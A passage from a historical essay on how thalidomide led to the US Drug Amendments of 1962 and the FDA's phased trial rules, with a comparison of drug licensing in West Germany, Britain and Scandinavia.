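The August amendments changed most of the bill. Eastland told the Senate that they affected the sections on factory inspection, manufacturing standards, the approval procedure, safety and efficacy, labels, and antibiotics. Congress made further changes after the committee finished. The main provisions fared as follows.

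| Provision | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of efficacy | Kefauver's bill | Rescued |
| Generic names on labels, side effects in advertisements | Kefauver's bill | Rescued |
| FDA approval in place of the sixty-day clock; immediate suspension of a drug that poses an imminent hazard | Sections that the committee revised in August | Rescued or added |
| Animal tests before human trials | Senate amendment of August 23 | Added |
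| Patients' consent to experimental drugs | Congress, after August 20 | Added |
| Compulsory licensing of patents | Kefauver's bill | Lost |
| New patent test for altered drugs | Kefauver's bill | Lost |
| Filing of patent agreements | Kefauver's bill | Lost |
| License for each drug at each plant | Kefauver's subcommittee | Lost; registration replaced it |

A weaker drug bill was ready for a Senate vote on July 19, and Congress might have passed it without the scandal, perhaps with some form of efficacy rule, so "rescued" may be too strong for some of these. The additions are easier to credit to thalidomide. For example, the final law required patients' consent, which Eastland's long summary of the committee's text does not mention.

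The thalidomide disaster did not help the bill's price provisions. On August 23 Kefauver tried to restore compulsory licensing in a narrower form. A competitor could demand a license only if the patent was at least three years old and the company charged druggists more than five times its production cost, including a share of its research spending. The competitor would pay an 8 percent royalty. Kefauver pointed out that the prices of patented antibiotics had not changed from 1951 until his hearings, while unpatented penicillin had become steadily cheaper.

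Eastland replied that companies would do no research if their patents lasted only three years. Opponents also quoted Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had organized American science during the Second World War, as predicting severe cuts in drug research. Kefauver noted that Bush had until recently been chairman of Merck. Sam Ervin of North Carolina said a company could avoid the rule by cutting its markup from 500 percent to 499.9 percent.

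Several senators were angry about prices but doubted the remedy. John Carroll of Colorado called the profits unconscionable, but voted against Kefauver's amendment because he thought it might be unconstitutional. John Pastore of Rhode Island also thought it was the wrong solution, but he voted for it as a protest.

The Senate rejected the amendment by 53 votes to 28. Later that day it passed the bill without opposition and removed the word "antitrust" from its title. The New York Times headline, *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous*, also called the vote a victory for Kefauver but noted that he had lost on prices. In October, Time's *Medicine* (1962) predicted that the law would not lower the price of any drug and might raise some by a few cents.

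### An efficacy rule after a safety failure

Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a rule requiring proof of efficacy would not by itself have kept it off the U.S. market. The existing safety rule did keep it off, with some luck. Yet the efficacy requirement became the best-known part of the 1962 law.

The American episode had exposed two more specific weaknesses, the sixty-day default and the loose exemption for investigational drugs. Congress fixed the first by requiring the FDA's approval. The agency was already working on the second, and had proposed stricter rules for drug trials in August 1962, before the Senate voted. Eastland acknowledged that existing law already let the FDA require records and reports from companies testing new drugs. A short amendment ending the sixty-day default, together with the new FDA rules on trials, would have dealt with most of what had gone wrong.

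Congress went further because Kefauver's bill was ready. He had spent years collecting evidence that companies sold drugs that didn't work, and the bill senators took up when they suddenly wanted to act already contained the efficacy rule.

Safety and efficacy are connected, though. Regulators cannot decide how much risk to accept from a drug without knowing how much good it does. Well-run efficacy trials also produce better evidence about side effects than Merrell's file contained. Long, careful trials might well have revealed the nerve damage earlier. They would probably have missed the birth defects, which would have shown up only if enough women had taken the drug during the few weeks of pregnancy when it was dangerous. Tests in pregnant animals were a more direct remedy, and Time reported that the new law would require them.

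### Why the bill passed

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explains how a remedy can exist before the problem it is supposed to solve. He describes three "streams" that develop largely independently: the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work out, and the political mood. Occasionally all three come together for a short period, called a policy window. Advocates who have been waiting with a proposal then attach it to the problem that everyone is talking about.

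Kefauver did almost exactly this. His experience also suggests that an advocate can't attach just any proposal to a crisis. People frightened by a dangerous pill could easily see why companies should have to test their drugs properly. An efficacy rule looked like part of proper testing, but shorter patents did not.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland calls the events that open such windows "focusing events." They are sudden and fairly rare, they cause harm or suggest that worse harm is possible, and the public and policymakers learn about them at almost the same time. Thalidomide fits this definition only loosely, because the harm built up over several years, mostly in other countries, and American officials knew about it months before most of the public did. The sudden part was the news coverage, which Kefauver's staff had helped to start. The German withdrawal in November 1961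 and Taussig's evidence the next spring had not been enough to save the bill. The story of Kelsey and the near miss did much more to save it, although it described the same drug and injuries.

Higby (2017), in *Looking Back at Pharmacy and the Kefauver Hearings*, calls it well known that Congress passed the law in response to thalidomide. People argued about the credit even in 1962. *Time*, which was openly hostile to Kefauver, credited the national shock, not his three-year investigation. Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois told the Senate that thalidomide had proved Kefauver right, and that men who had fought him were now joining the bandwagon. He then asked, "can mankind educate itself only by disaster and tragedy?" Congress acted that summer because of the shock, but much of what it enacted came out of Kefauver's investigation.

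Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the study of the 1938 Act with Sin, gives more weight to the FDA itself. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the agency's drug regulation, he argues that its reviewers had already begun to consider efficacy in the 1950s, so the 1962 law partly wrote existing practice into statute. He also argues that the agency's reputation for expertise and protecting the public helped it gain power.

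Swann says that FDA staff sometimes judged drugs' efficacy before 1962. According to the FDA, its staff drafted provisions to prevent another thalidomide disaster, and Kefauver added them to his bill. The health department had an experienced drafter in Theodore Ellenbogen, who had written most of its bills on food, drugs and cosmetics, according to the National Library of Medicine.

The FDA's reputation also helps explain why Congress gave the agency more power instead of blaming it. The FDA had not known how widely Merrell was distributing thalidomide, and the press could have treated the episode as a failure of government. But the first big story was about Kelsey, so most people heard about an agency that had protected them.

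Carpenter's argument explains the timing less well. The FDA's habits and reputation were much the same in June 1962, when the bill was losing ground, as in August, when the Senate passed it unanimously. Existing practice was also narrower than the new law, covering only selected cases. The scandal still best explains why the bill's prospects changed so suddenly.

The industry's interests probably made the final votes easier. Once the patent provisions were removed, the largest companies had much less to lose. Time magazine predicted that the law would make little difference to them because their standards were already high, while weaker competitors would have to spend money and some might close. Kefauver himself praised the industry for helping to improve the final bill. Capture theory would predict something like this, but the companies had fought the bill for more than a year, so their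 interests explain the lack of opposition at the end better than they explain why the law passed.

### The conditions that held in 1962

These accounts suggest six conditions that helped turn a near miss into a licensing law. They can be checked against other cases, including AI.

1. A drafted bill. Senators had already gone through S. 1552 line by line, so the committee needed only two weeks of meetings to strengthen it.
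2. An agency able to administer it. The FDA had been reviewing new drugs for 24 years. It was badly short of resources, however. In a letter to the New York Times that August, the Johns Hopkins physician Frederick Wolff called it "the Cinderella of the health agencies" and doubted that a planned 25 percent increase in its facilities would be enough.
3. Identifiable victims. The injuries were visible at birth, and newspapers could show readers the children. A rise in some common illness would have been much harder to see.
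4. A clear cause. Lenz and McBride had traced the malformations to one drug. Legislators did not have to settle a long scientific argument before acting.
5. Press attention. Reports in the spring had little effect. The coverage after July 15 was much heavier and had an American heroine.
6. Presidential support. Kennedy had backed an efficacy rule in March, but in August he warned the public himself and sent the committee specific amendments.

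One successful case cannot show which of these conditions were necessary. The conditions also affected each other. Kefauver's staff created some of the press attention, and Kennedy's August amendments were partly a response to it.

Several of these conditions also held in 1938, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, yet Congress chose a notification system. One important difference was that the FDA then had no experience reviewing new drugs before sale.

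## What the law required and how phased trials were built, 1962–1973

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) changed the 1938 Act to make efficacy a condition of sale and ended the rule that a drug became legal if the FDA did nothing. The FDA set out the three-phase trial system in its own regulations, using a power it had held since 1938. The words "phase 1" do not appear in the law. The FDA did not issue a detailed definition of a "well-controlled" trial until 1969.

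### Approval in place of silence

Under the amended section 505, no one could ship a new drug across state lines without an approved application. Once a company filed, the FDA had 180 days to approve the application or offer a hearing. The company had 30 days to accept, and the hearing had to begin within another 90. The agency then had to decide within 90 days after the deadline it set for final written arguments. A company that lost could take the case to a federal court of appeals.

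The 1938 law already let the FDA postpone a drug for 180 days, but under the 1962 amendments the drug stayed off the market if the agency missed that deadline. Under this rule, Kelsey and her colleagues could have held thalidomide back without writing to Merrell. The rule also meant that a slow agency could keep a good drug from patients, a harm that economists later tried to measure.

Congress also made it easier to take a dangerous drug off the market. The new law allowed the immediate suspension of a drug that posed an "imminent hazard to the public health", with an expedited hearing afterward instead of beforehand. Only the Secretary or acting Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could use this power, and he could not delegate it to the FDA.

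Drugs with effective applications under the old law had two years before the FDA could withdraw them for lack of efficacy.

### Substantial evidence

The amendments kept the 1938 Act's grounds for refusing an application, which all concerned safety or manufacturing, and added two. The FDA now also had to refuse a drug if its labeling was false or misleading, or if there was no "substantial evidence" that the drug would have the effect its label claimed.

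The law defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by experts qualified to evaluate the drug. Such experts had to be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the results that the drug would have the effect stated on its label.

This test applied to the company's own claims, and the company did not have to show that its drug was better than existing ones. Eugene Beesley, president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the manufacturers' association, had told Kefauver's subcommittee that he supported a test of this kind. The test was still demanding for a company that made many claims. Merrell would have needed evidence for each of the many uses it listed for Kevadon.

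The drug industry later argued that "substantial evidence" was a weak standard. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (Latchum, 1970), a federal court decision, traces how the Senate Judiciary Committee arrived at the phrase. The committee's July 1962 bill used it without defining it, which Kennedy called inadequate in his August proposals. The committee then compared it with a "preponderant evidence" test, under which a company could make a claim only if most qualified experts thought the evidence supported it. The committee expected responsible experts to disagree about drugs much of the time and did not want disagreement alone to block a claim, so it kept "substantial evidence" and added the definition.

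The committee's report listed four reasons for rejecting a claim:

- The investigations were not adequate.
- They were not well controlled.
- The experts who ran them were not qualified to evaluate the drug.
- The experts could not fairly and responsibly draw their conclusions from the results.

The standard therefore depended more on the quality of a drug's trials than on how many experts believed in it. A drug with good trials could be approved even if most specialists doubted it, and a popular drug without them could be rejected.

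### Factories, side effects and advertising

The rest of the law dealt mostly with what companies did once they were making and selling a drug.

Under the 1962 amendments, a drug counted as adulterated if its maker did not follow "current good manufacturing practice". The FDA no longer had to find a defect in the tablets themselves, because poor methods or controls at the factory were enough. Congress also extended batch certification, in which the government checked each batch before sale, from certain antibiotics to all antibiotics for human use, though the FDA could exempt makers with a good record.

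To track side effects, the law required companies with approved drugs to keep records of clinical experience and send the FDA whatever reports its regulations required. The agency could withdraw a drug's approval if the company repeatedly or deliberately failed to do so. These rules responded directly to behavior like Grünenthal's denials of nerve damage.

The 1962 amendments required every drug factory to register each year and the FDA to inspect it at least once every two years. In plants that made prescription drugs, inspectors could now examine records, files and manufacturing controls as well as equipment and materials. They could not demand financial or pricing data, or most sales data, even though the law grew out of an investigation of drug prices.

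The law required prescription drug advertisements to give the drug's generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name. They also had to include a brief summary of side effects, effectiveness, and contraindications, meaning the conditions in which patients should not take the drug. Congress moved control of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission, which had won it in 1938, to the FDA. Although drugs now needed a license, the FDA could not require companies to submit advertisements for approval in advance, except in extraordinary circumstances.

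### New conditions for testing drugs on people

Congress kept the exemption for investigational drugs that Merrell had used, but listed three conditions that the FDA could attach to it:

- Before any testing in people, the company would have to report on preclinical tests, including animal tests, that were adequate to justify the trial.
- Each investigator would have to sign an agreement to supervise the patients, either personally or through investigators responsible to him, and not to pass the drug on to other doctors or clinics.
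- The company would have to keep records and send the FDA enough data to evaluate the drug's safety and effectiveness.

Under the law, regulations "may" include these conditions. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to require animal testing before human trials, although people often describe the testing as a requirement of the 1962 law.

The consent provision, however, used the word "shall", so the regulations had to make investigators certify that they would tell people a drug was experimental and obtain their consent. This applied to people who received the comparison treatment as well as those who received the new drug. But investigators could skip consent if they thought it was not feasible or, in their professional judgment, contrary to the person's best interests. The second exception was so broad that a doctor who believed the word "experimental" would frighten an anxious patient could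 have used it to say nothing.

The law also did not require investigators to report directly to the FDA. They sent their results to the company, which then reported to the agency. The new rules made it an offense to leave out a required report, but the FDA still depended on companies to pass on bad news, as it had with Merrell.

### How the FDA wrote the phases

The FDA proposed its investigational new drug (IND) rules in August 1962, while Congress was still working on the bill. According to an FDA history of drug trials, the 1938 law did not specify which tests a company had to run, so officials had to negotiate over them. The IND rules turned this bargaining into a general procedure.

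The agency made the rules final in January 1963. According to MacFarlan's Associated Press analysis, *FDA To Use New Authority*, they took effect on February 7. The part of the 1962 law that dealt with trials did not take effect until May 1, so the new trial system operated for almost three months without the provisions that people usually credit with creating it.

Other regulations followed. On February 14, the Federal Register (1963), the government's daily journal of rules, published proposals on manufacturing, labeling and advertising, and new drug applications. On June 20, the FDA announced three sets of regulations on manufacturing, effectiveness and promotion.

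Under the IND rules, a company had to file a notice that described the drug, its preclinical tests, the investigators and the planned trials. The plan had three phases. The 1963 rules grouped the first two as "clinical pharmacology" and called the third the "clinical trial". The current wording dates from a 1987 revision, which FDA's *new drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations* calls the "IND Rewrite". The table below uses the current wording, from *Phases of an investigation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, so its numbers show typical modern practice, not what the FDA expected in 1963.

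| Phase | Who takes part | What the studies ask | Typical size | What must come out of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Healthy volunteers or patients | How the body handles the drug, and what side effects appear as the dose rises | 20 to 80 | Enough information to design a well-controlled phase 2 study |
| 2 | Patients with the condition | Whether the drug works for that condition, and what its common short-term side effects are | Up to several hundred | Preliminary evidence that the drug works |
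| 3 | A larger group of patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what the label should tell doctors | Several hundred to several thousand | Evidence to support an application for approval |

Companies generally run the phases in order, although the phases may overlap. The order limits how many people take a drug while little is known about it. A drug that proves toxic in phase 1 may harm a few dozen closely observed people, whereas Merrell distributed thalidomide without any such limit.

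Drugs also drop out of development at each phase. In its guide for the public, the FDA estimates that about 33 percent of drugs move on from phase 2, and 25 to 30 percent from phase 3. By those figures, fewer than one in ten of the drugs that enter phase 2 get through both.

The trial stage is still closer to a notification system than to licensing. Today a company may begin testing a drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its IND application, unless the agency orders it to hold off. The United States requires a license only to sell the drug, which makes some sense when the first trial involves 20 people and a sale could involve millions.

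### How "well-controlled" gained its meaning

Neither the law nor the first IND rules defined what made a trial adequate or well controlled. Science News' *New Drug Proposals Set No Standards for Tests* (1962) had raised the problem in its headline that August. The omission mattered little while a company and the FDA could agree on the evidence for a new drug. It became important in the late 1960s, when the agency began removing older drugs that lacked proof of efficacy and their makers resisted.

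In September 1969 the FDA issued rules that defined a well-controlled trial. The rules took effect at once, without a request for comments, and a federal court in Delaware struck them down for that reason. The court also found that they departed substantially from how the agency had been judging older drugs. So seven years after Congress defined "substantial evidence," the FDA had still been willing to consider looser kinds.

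The agency proposed similar rules in February 1970. Comments came from two trade associations, fifteen drug companies and one professor of pharmacology. The final version, issued on May 8, had five main requirements for a study:

1. It had to state its objectives clearly.
2. It had to select suitable patients and assign them to groups in a way that minimized bias. The groups had to be comparable in such things as age, sex, the severity of the disease and the use of other drugs.
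3. It had to explain how the investigators observed and recorded results, and what they did to reduce bias among patients and observers.
4. It had to compare the drug with something else. This could be a placebo, no treatment, another drug known to work, or records of earlier patients.
5. It had to summarize how the investigators analyzed the data.

Doctors' reports from their own practice could support such a study but could not replace it. The FDA could waive some of the requirements when they did not reasonably apply.

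The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association sued again. It largely accepted these principles for entirely new drugs, but it wanted them to be only guidelines, and it wanted a lower standard for drugs from before 1962. It argued that Congress had meant to allow any drug that a substantial number of experts believed in. Judge Latchum rejected this argument in October 1970. He read the law as requiring trials that were as sound and objective as humanly possible, for both old and new drugs. He called the five requirements minimal and pointed out that a study could meet all of them and still be bad, for example if the investigators chose the wrong patients.

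*Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), a U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Lutrexin, a drug that its maker, Hynson, recommended for premature labor, miscarriage and painful periods. When Hynson first applied to sell it, the FDA said the company's studies were not controlled well enough to support its claims, but let the application take effect in 1953 because the 1938 law covered only safety. When reviewers later asked for proof of efficacy, Hynson sent a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It later added more data, but the FDA withdrew approval of the drug without a hearing.

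The Court endorsed the 1970 standards. Nobody in the case disputed that they expressed established scientific principles, and the justices thought the history of the 1962 law justified such strict standards. They wrote that doctors' impressions and beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous". They also ruled that the FDA could deny a hearing to a company that had no study meeting the standards on its face. Without this rule, a company with no good trials could have kept its drug on sale for years while it argued the case. Hynson got a hearing because a majority thought it had submitted just enough evidence to deserve one.

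The decision also closed a way around licensing. Under the law, a drug was not "new", and needed no approval, if experts generally recognized it as safe and effective and it had been in use long enough. Hynson wanted to prove this recognition with doctors' testimony and published reports. The Court held that the recognition had to rest on the same substantial evidence as an approval. Otherwise a company could have avoided controlled trials by finding enough doctors to vouch for its drug.

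### What existed before 1962

Controlled trials predated the 1962 law. British researchers had run a randomized trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis in the late 1940s. Congress had required proof of efficacy for some antibiotics since 1945, beginning with penicillin. The FDA's criticism of Lutrexin shows that its reviewers could recognize a poorly controlled study in the early 1950s, even when they could not reject a drug for it.

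Witnesses at Kefauver's hearings treated controlled trials as a well-established method. Harry Dowling of the University of Illinois explained the placebo effect, in which patients improve because they expect to, and double-blinding, in which neither patients nor investigators know who is receiving the drug. Charles May of New York University said that doctors' collected impressions had not stopped them from believing in leeches for hundreds of years.

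Companies did not have to run good trials, even though the methods were known. Louis Goodman, co-author of a standard pharmacology textbook, testified that the anecdotes and uncontrolled studies in material submitted to the FDA repeatedly dismayed people who saw it. He said this was true of even the best companies, so Merrell's weak file was probably not unusual.

The phases also built on existing practice, since careful researchers already tended to begin with a few people and move on to more. The new rules required companies to write the sequence down in advance, show it to the FDA and keep records as they went. Between 1962 and 1973, Congress, the FDA and the courts made the method compulsory.

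### Would phased trials have caught thalidomide?

Whether a trial reveals a harm depends on how common the harm is and how many people in the trial could suffer it. Suppose a drug harms each person who takes it with probability *p*. The chance that *n* people all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this chance is 5 percent, *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So, by the "rule of three", if *n* people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the 95 percent upper bound on the risk of that harm is about 3/*n*.

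The rule shows why larger trials are better at finding rare harms. If none of the 80 people in phase 1 has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be almost 4 percent. If none of 300 people in phase 2 has it, the rate could be as high as 1 percent, and with 3,000 people in phase 3, the limit falls to 0.1 percent.

Thalidomide could deform a baby only if the mother took it between about the fifth and seventh weeks of pregnancy, so only women who took it in those weeks count toward *n*. If a trial of 3,000 people included 30 such women and none of their babies were deformed, *n* would be 30 and the upper bound on the risk would be 10 percent.

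The table uses McBride's rough estimate of 20 percent for the risk to an exposed baby. The second row allows for a controlled trial, which might give half of the women a placebo.

| Trial of 3,000 people | Women who take the drug in the sensitive weeks | Expected number of malformed babies | Chance of seeing none | Upper bound on the risk if there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 women in the sensitive weeks, all on the drug | 30 | 6 | 0.1% | 10% |
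| 30 women in the sensitive weeks, half on a placebo | 15 | 3 | 3.5% | 20% |
| No pregnant women | 0 | 0 | 100% | None |

On these assumptions, a trial that included the 30 women would almost certainly have produced affected babies. Doctors would have had a good chance of noticing, because phocomelia was so rare that even two cases among 30 births would have been alarming. The chance of at least two cases is about 99 percent if all 30 women took the drug, and about 83 percent if half of them took a placebo.

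The assumptions are generous, though. Several hundred of Merrell's 15,000 to 20,000 patients, perhaps 2 percent, were pregnant, and some of them were past the dangerous weeks. A trial of 3,000 ordinary patients might well have included fewer than 30 women in those weeks. Researchers would also have had to follow them until they gave birth, more than seven months after they took the drug, and a study of a sleeping pill could easily have ended by then.

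Merrell's distribution of thalidomide was several times the size of a large phase 3 trial, but it did not reveal the danger because nobody systematically recorded which women had taken the drug and what happened to their children. Phased trials with proper records would have been an improvement even if they were much smaller.

The same method could miss a weaker teratogen. If a drug harmed 5 percent of exposed babies, a group of 30 exposed women would have no affected babies about 21 percent of the time. If it harmed 1 percent, they would have none about 74 percent of the time, and investigators would need about 300 exposed women for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. They would then have to distinguish cases caused by the drug from the abnormalities that occur without any drug, which McBride put at about 1.5 percent of births.

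The trial in the first row also has an ethical problem, because it would reveal the danger by injuring about six children. The consent rule would not have protected them, since investigators could not have warned the mothers about a risk that nobody had identified. This is a strong reason to keep pregnant women out of trials, at least until some evidence suggests that a drug is safe for them.

But leaving pregnant women out produces the third row of the table. Even if the trial enrolled 3,000 people, or 30,000, and reported no birth defects, the risk in pregnancy could still be anything from zero to 100 percent. If doctors then prescribed the drug to pregnant women, the first real test would take place after approval, on many more women than a trial would have enrolled.

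### Testing for harm to the fetus

Requiring proof of efficacy would not have solved this problem, because thalidomide did help people sleep. The rule could have somewhat reduced the number of women exposed by shortening Merrell's long list of uses, but many pregnant women sleep badly and might still have taken the drug for that.

Reproductive toxicity testing looks directly for birth defects. Researchers give a drug to pregnant animals while the offspring's organs and limbs are forming, then examine the offspring. They can study as many exposed pregnancies as they need, use doses that would be unacceptable in people, and finish before any pregnant woman takes the drug. If the results are bad, the company can drop the drug or keep it away from women who might become pregnant.

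The FDA could ask for such tests without an efficacy rule, because the 1938 Act already let it refuse an application that lacked adequate safety tests by "all methods reasonably applicable". The 1962 amendments kept that ground for refusal and added the power to require animal results before human trials began. These safety provisions, rather than the efficacy rule, gave the agency a way to prevent another thalidomide, if it used them to ask about a drug's effects in pregnancy.

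Animal tests can miss a drug's potential to cause birth defects if they use the wrong species. Rats and mice are fairly resistant to thalidomide's effects on the limbs, while rabbits and monkeys are much more sensitive. Somers, the Distillers pharmacologist, produced malformed rabbits with the drug in 1962. A company that tested only pregnant rats in 1960 might have filed reassuring results in good faith. In 1966 the FDA issued guidelines for reproductive studies that called for testing for malformations in two species, usually a rodent and the rabbit.

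## How other countries responded to the same drug, 1961–1978

Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 West German children, roughly 300 times the official American count, yet West Germany did not require companies to get approval for new drugs until January 1978. The United States began requiring it in 1962 and Britain in 1971, so harm alone does not explain when countries adopted licensing. Sweden and Norway had already required approval for decades, and companies still sold thalidomide there.

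### The West German rules before 1961

West Germany formally had a stricter rule than the United States when Grünenthal launched Contergan in 1957. Voit's *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion for the federal health ministry, describes a February 1943 regulation that banned the manufacture of new ready-made medicines unless the authorities granted an exception. Medical News Today's *How the thalidomide scandal led to safer drugs* reports that West German authorities licensed thalidomide for sale without a prescription in July 1956.

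The permit rule seems to have been a weak barrier in practice. Schering, a Berlin company, began selling the tablet form of its hormone drug Duogynon on October 1, 1958. According to Voit, Berlin's health authority issued the permit six weeks later.

In January 1959 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the regulation void. For the next two and a half years, the main legal tool against a dangerous medicine was a clause in the trade code. It let the states stop a business from selling medicinal chemicals if they could establish, not just suspect, that the way it operated endangered life or health. Federal officials could not stop a drug, because the law that set up the Federal Health Office gave it only research, statistics and some narcotics duties.

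### The Medicines Act of 1961

West Germany's parliament passed the country's first national drug law on May 16, 1961, six months before Lenz warned Grünenthal. The law was therefore not a result of the Contergan disaster, as some histories claim. Health officials' first draft dated from May 1956 and the government's bill from July 1958. The government said it needed the law because factories had taken over drug production from pharmacists, who by then made only 12 to 15 percent of medicines.

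The Act required manufacturers to have a permit, which depended on their reliability and their premises. It also set up a register of ready-made drugs at the Federal Health Office. A company had to list a drug's ingredients. If the drug contained a substance whose effects were not generally known, the company also had to attach a report on the tests, who carried them out and any side effects.

The office checked only that the report had been submitted. If it had, the company had a right to registration, even if the report described a dangerous drug. The parliamentary committee had wanted this because it thought the manufacturer should be clearly responsible for safety and efficacy. West Germany's new system was therefore weaker than the American notification system of 1938, which at least let the FDA refuse a drug because its data were bad.

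The Act did ban drugs that caused more harm in normal use than medical science could justify. But the states enforced the ban, and again they needed an established danger to act. Lawyers who wrote about the later Contergan trial complained that prosecutors could not in practice prove that a drug met this test.

BfArM's *History*, an account by today's German drug regulator, says that registration was the only requirement for drugs at the time of the disaster. But that requirement took effect only on October 1, 1961, about eight weeks before Grünenthal withdrew Contergan.

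Duogynon shows how West Germany's new drug law worked once the dangers of thalidomide were widely known. Doctors used the drug as a pregnancy test because it brought on bleeding in women who were not pregnant. On November 30, 1961, experts at a West German hearing raised the suspicion that Duogynon, like thalidomide, could cause malformations. The Federal Health Office discussed the injectable version with Schering from February to October 1962, but it had no legal ground to refuse registration and registered the drug on August 7.

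### From registration to approval

West Germany responded to the disaster with an amendment that took effect in June 1964. It required companies to submit a fuller report on pharmacological and clinical tests, including possible side effects. The Federal Health Office could now turn down an application if the company had done too little testing, but it still could not test the drug itself. Voit cites a 1974 dissertation by Andreas Miller, who concluded that the office had to register a drug even if the company's own results cast serious doubt on its safety. In that case, the office could only warn the states.

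The government also paid for a study of pregnancy and child development, which cost 21 million marks and followed 14,800 women and their children from 1964 to 1973, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. The study was a poor test of medicines because the analysis left out women with existing gynecological illnesses and women who kept taking prescription drugs, who together accounted for 59 percent of the pregnancies. Six of the 355 pages in the statistician's final report covered medication. The study identified no new drug that caused malformations, and in 1978 the British health minister used its negative results to resist calls for an inquiry into hormone pregnancy tests.

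A ministry draft of March 1971 would have let the Federal Health Office judge whether a drug was safe enough to register. Parliament was dissolved before it could vote on the draft. An opposition bill proposed something similar. In 1975 the Federal Health Office gained an Institute for Drugs.

The law that introduced licensing in West Germany passed in August 1976 and took effect on January 1, 1978. Companies now had to prove a drug's quality, efficacy and safety before selling it, and officials examined the evidence. The Act also banned drugs on a well-founded suspicion of unjustifiable harm, because the government had concluded that the old standard of proof was nearly impossible to meet. The bill before the Bundestag, the federal parliament, kept a separate registration procedure for homeopathic remedies.

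The law made it easy to keep older products on the market. According to *Nachzulassung*, a page by the federal consumer protection office (BVL), a drug already on sale counted as authorized if the company reported it in the first half of 1978. That status lasted until April 30, 1990, and companies could extend it by applying for renewal. Almost thirty years after the disaster, a West German patient could therefore still take a drug that no official had examined.

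### Why it took sixteen years

The historian Arthur Daemmrich compared the United States and West Germany in a 2003 essay, *Regulatory Laws and Political Culture in the United States and Germany*, and in his book *Pharmacopolitics* (2004). He argues that the two countries had long divided the responsibility for protecting patients differently. In the United States, the FDA claimed that role for itself and kept its distance from companies. In West Germany, the medical profession, the industry and the government shared it and relied more on doctors' judgment. In his view, Americans took thalidomide as a reason to strengthen the FDA, while West Germans had no comparable agency to strengthen and many did not want one.

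In *The Impact of European Integration on the German System of Pharmaceutical Product Authorization*, Schmucker (2008) draws on Daemmrich and puts more weight on industry. He blames a "corporatist" political culture, in which governments make policy together with organized interests. Drug companies had high standing in this culture and prevented direct state control for a long time. West Germany's pharmaceutical industry was the second largest in the world, and many people saw it as part of the country's postwar recovery.

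The medical profession's behavior after the Contergan trial fits Daemmrich's account. Prosecutors tried Grünenthal employees from 1968 to 1970. The case ended without a conviction, but the final ruling said that companies had to act on a serious suspicion rather than wait for proof. Although doctors had a large share of the authority over medicines, the German Medical Association promptly announced that it would not be responsible for checking what companies said about their drugs, one of the main jobs that came with that authority.

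Daemmrich also contrasts Kelsey with Lenz. Kelsey's success strengthened the FDA, but no regulator could take credit for Lenz's findings because he worked at a university.

I think timing deserves more weight than these accounts give it.

West German legislators had just finished a drug law that had taken five years to prepare, and its main provisions were only weeks or months old when the disaster broke. Reopening the law meant admitting that it had failed immediately. In Washington, Kefauver's stronger bill was still waiting for a vote. Political culture also doesn't easily explain why West Germany passed a strict law in 1976. Schmucker points to two pressures behind that law besides thalidomide. Weak regulation at home had become an obstacle to exporting German drugs, and European law required a change.

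The European pressure came from Directive 65/65, adopted in January 1965 by the European Economic Community, whose six members included West Germany. Under the directive, no ready-made medicine could go on sale in a member country until that country's authorities had authorized it, based on quality, safety and efficacy. Its stated primary purpose was to protect public health without hindering the industry or trade in medicines, and its common rules were a step toward a common market.

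The directive required governments to change their own laws, so West German officials could not use it directly to refuse a drug. Schmucker notes a significant delay before the 1976 Act implemented it, and regards the Act's approval requirement as essentially based on European rules. The thalidomide disaster had made the public more willing to accept such a law, but had not been enough on its own to make West Germany adopt one.

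### Britain's voluntary committee

Distillers became a distributor of thalidomide in 1958, according to *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil*. British law had special controls on products such as vaccines, but a company could sell an ordinary new drug without showing anyone evidence that it was safe. Roughly 500 affected British children survived infancy, and many others died.

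The British government first responded by setting up the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, which had no legal powers. Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician, chaired the committee, and it began reviewing drugs in January 1964. The industry's trade associations promised that their members would not start clinical trials of a new drug, or sell it, against the committee's advice. The committee considered a drug's efficacy only when it affected the judgment of safety. It also asked doctors to report suspected side effects on yellow cards, a scheme that still exists.

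This was de facto licensing, government control that works like licensing although no law requires approval. It had an advantage over the West German system because Britain's reviewers could examine the evidence and object to it. They started about two years after the withdrawal, without waiting for Parliament. Companies had good reasons to cooperate, because they needed to restore confidence in new drugs and most of their prescriptions came from National Health Service doctors, who could hardly ignore a warning from the committee.

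But the promise was not legally binding. The Medicines Act 1968 replaced the arrangement with compulsory licenses based on safety, quality and efficacy, and licensing began in September 1971. As in West Germany, products already on sale could stay on the market while officials reviewed them. Britain thus had a working review in two years, but took almost ten to make it binding. The voluntary committee may have slowed the law by making it less urgent, or helped it by showing that review was practical, and the dates are consistent with both explanations.

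### Approval rules that already existed

Norway had required state approval for ready-made medicines since 1928 and Sweden since 1934, but neither rule kept thalidomide out. The Swedish company Astra sold it in Sweden as Neurosedyn from 1959, and just over 100 affected Swedish children survived. Norway had about ten recognized cases.

Sweden had about 14 thalidomide survivors per million people, compared with about 9 per million in Britain, where companies needed no approval. These counts are rough and depend on how long the drug was on sale and how doctors used it. Still, Sweden's approval rule clearly did not give pregnant women much protection from thalidomide.

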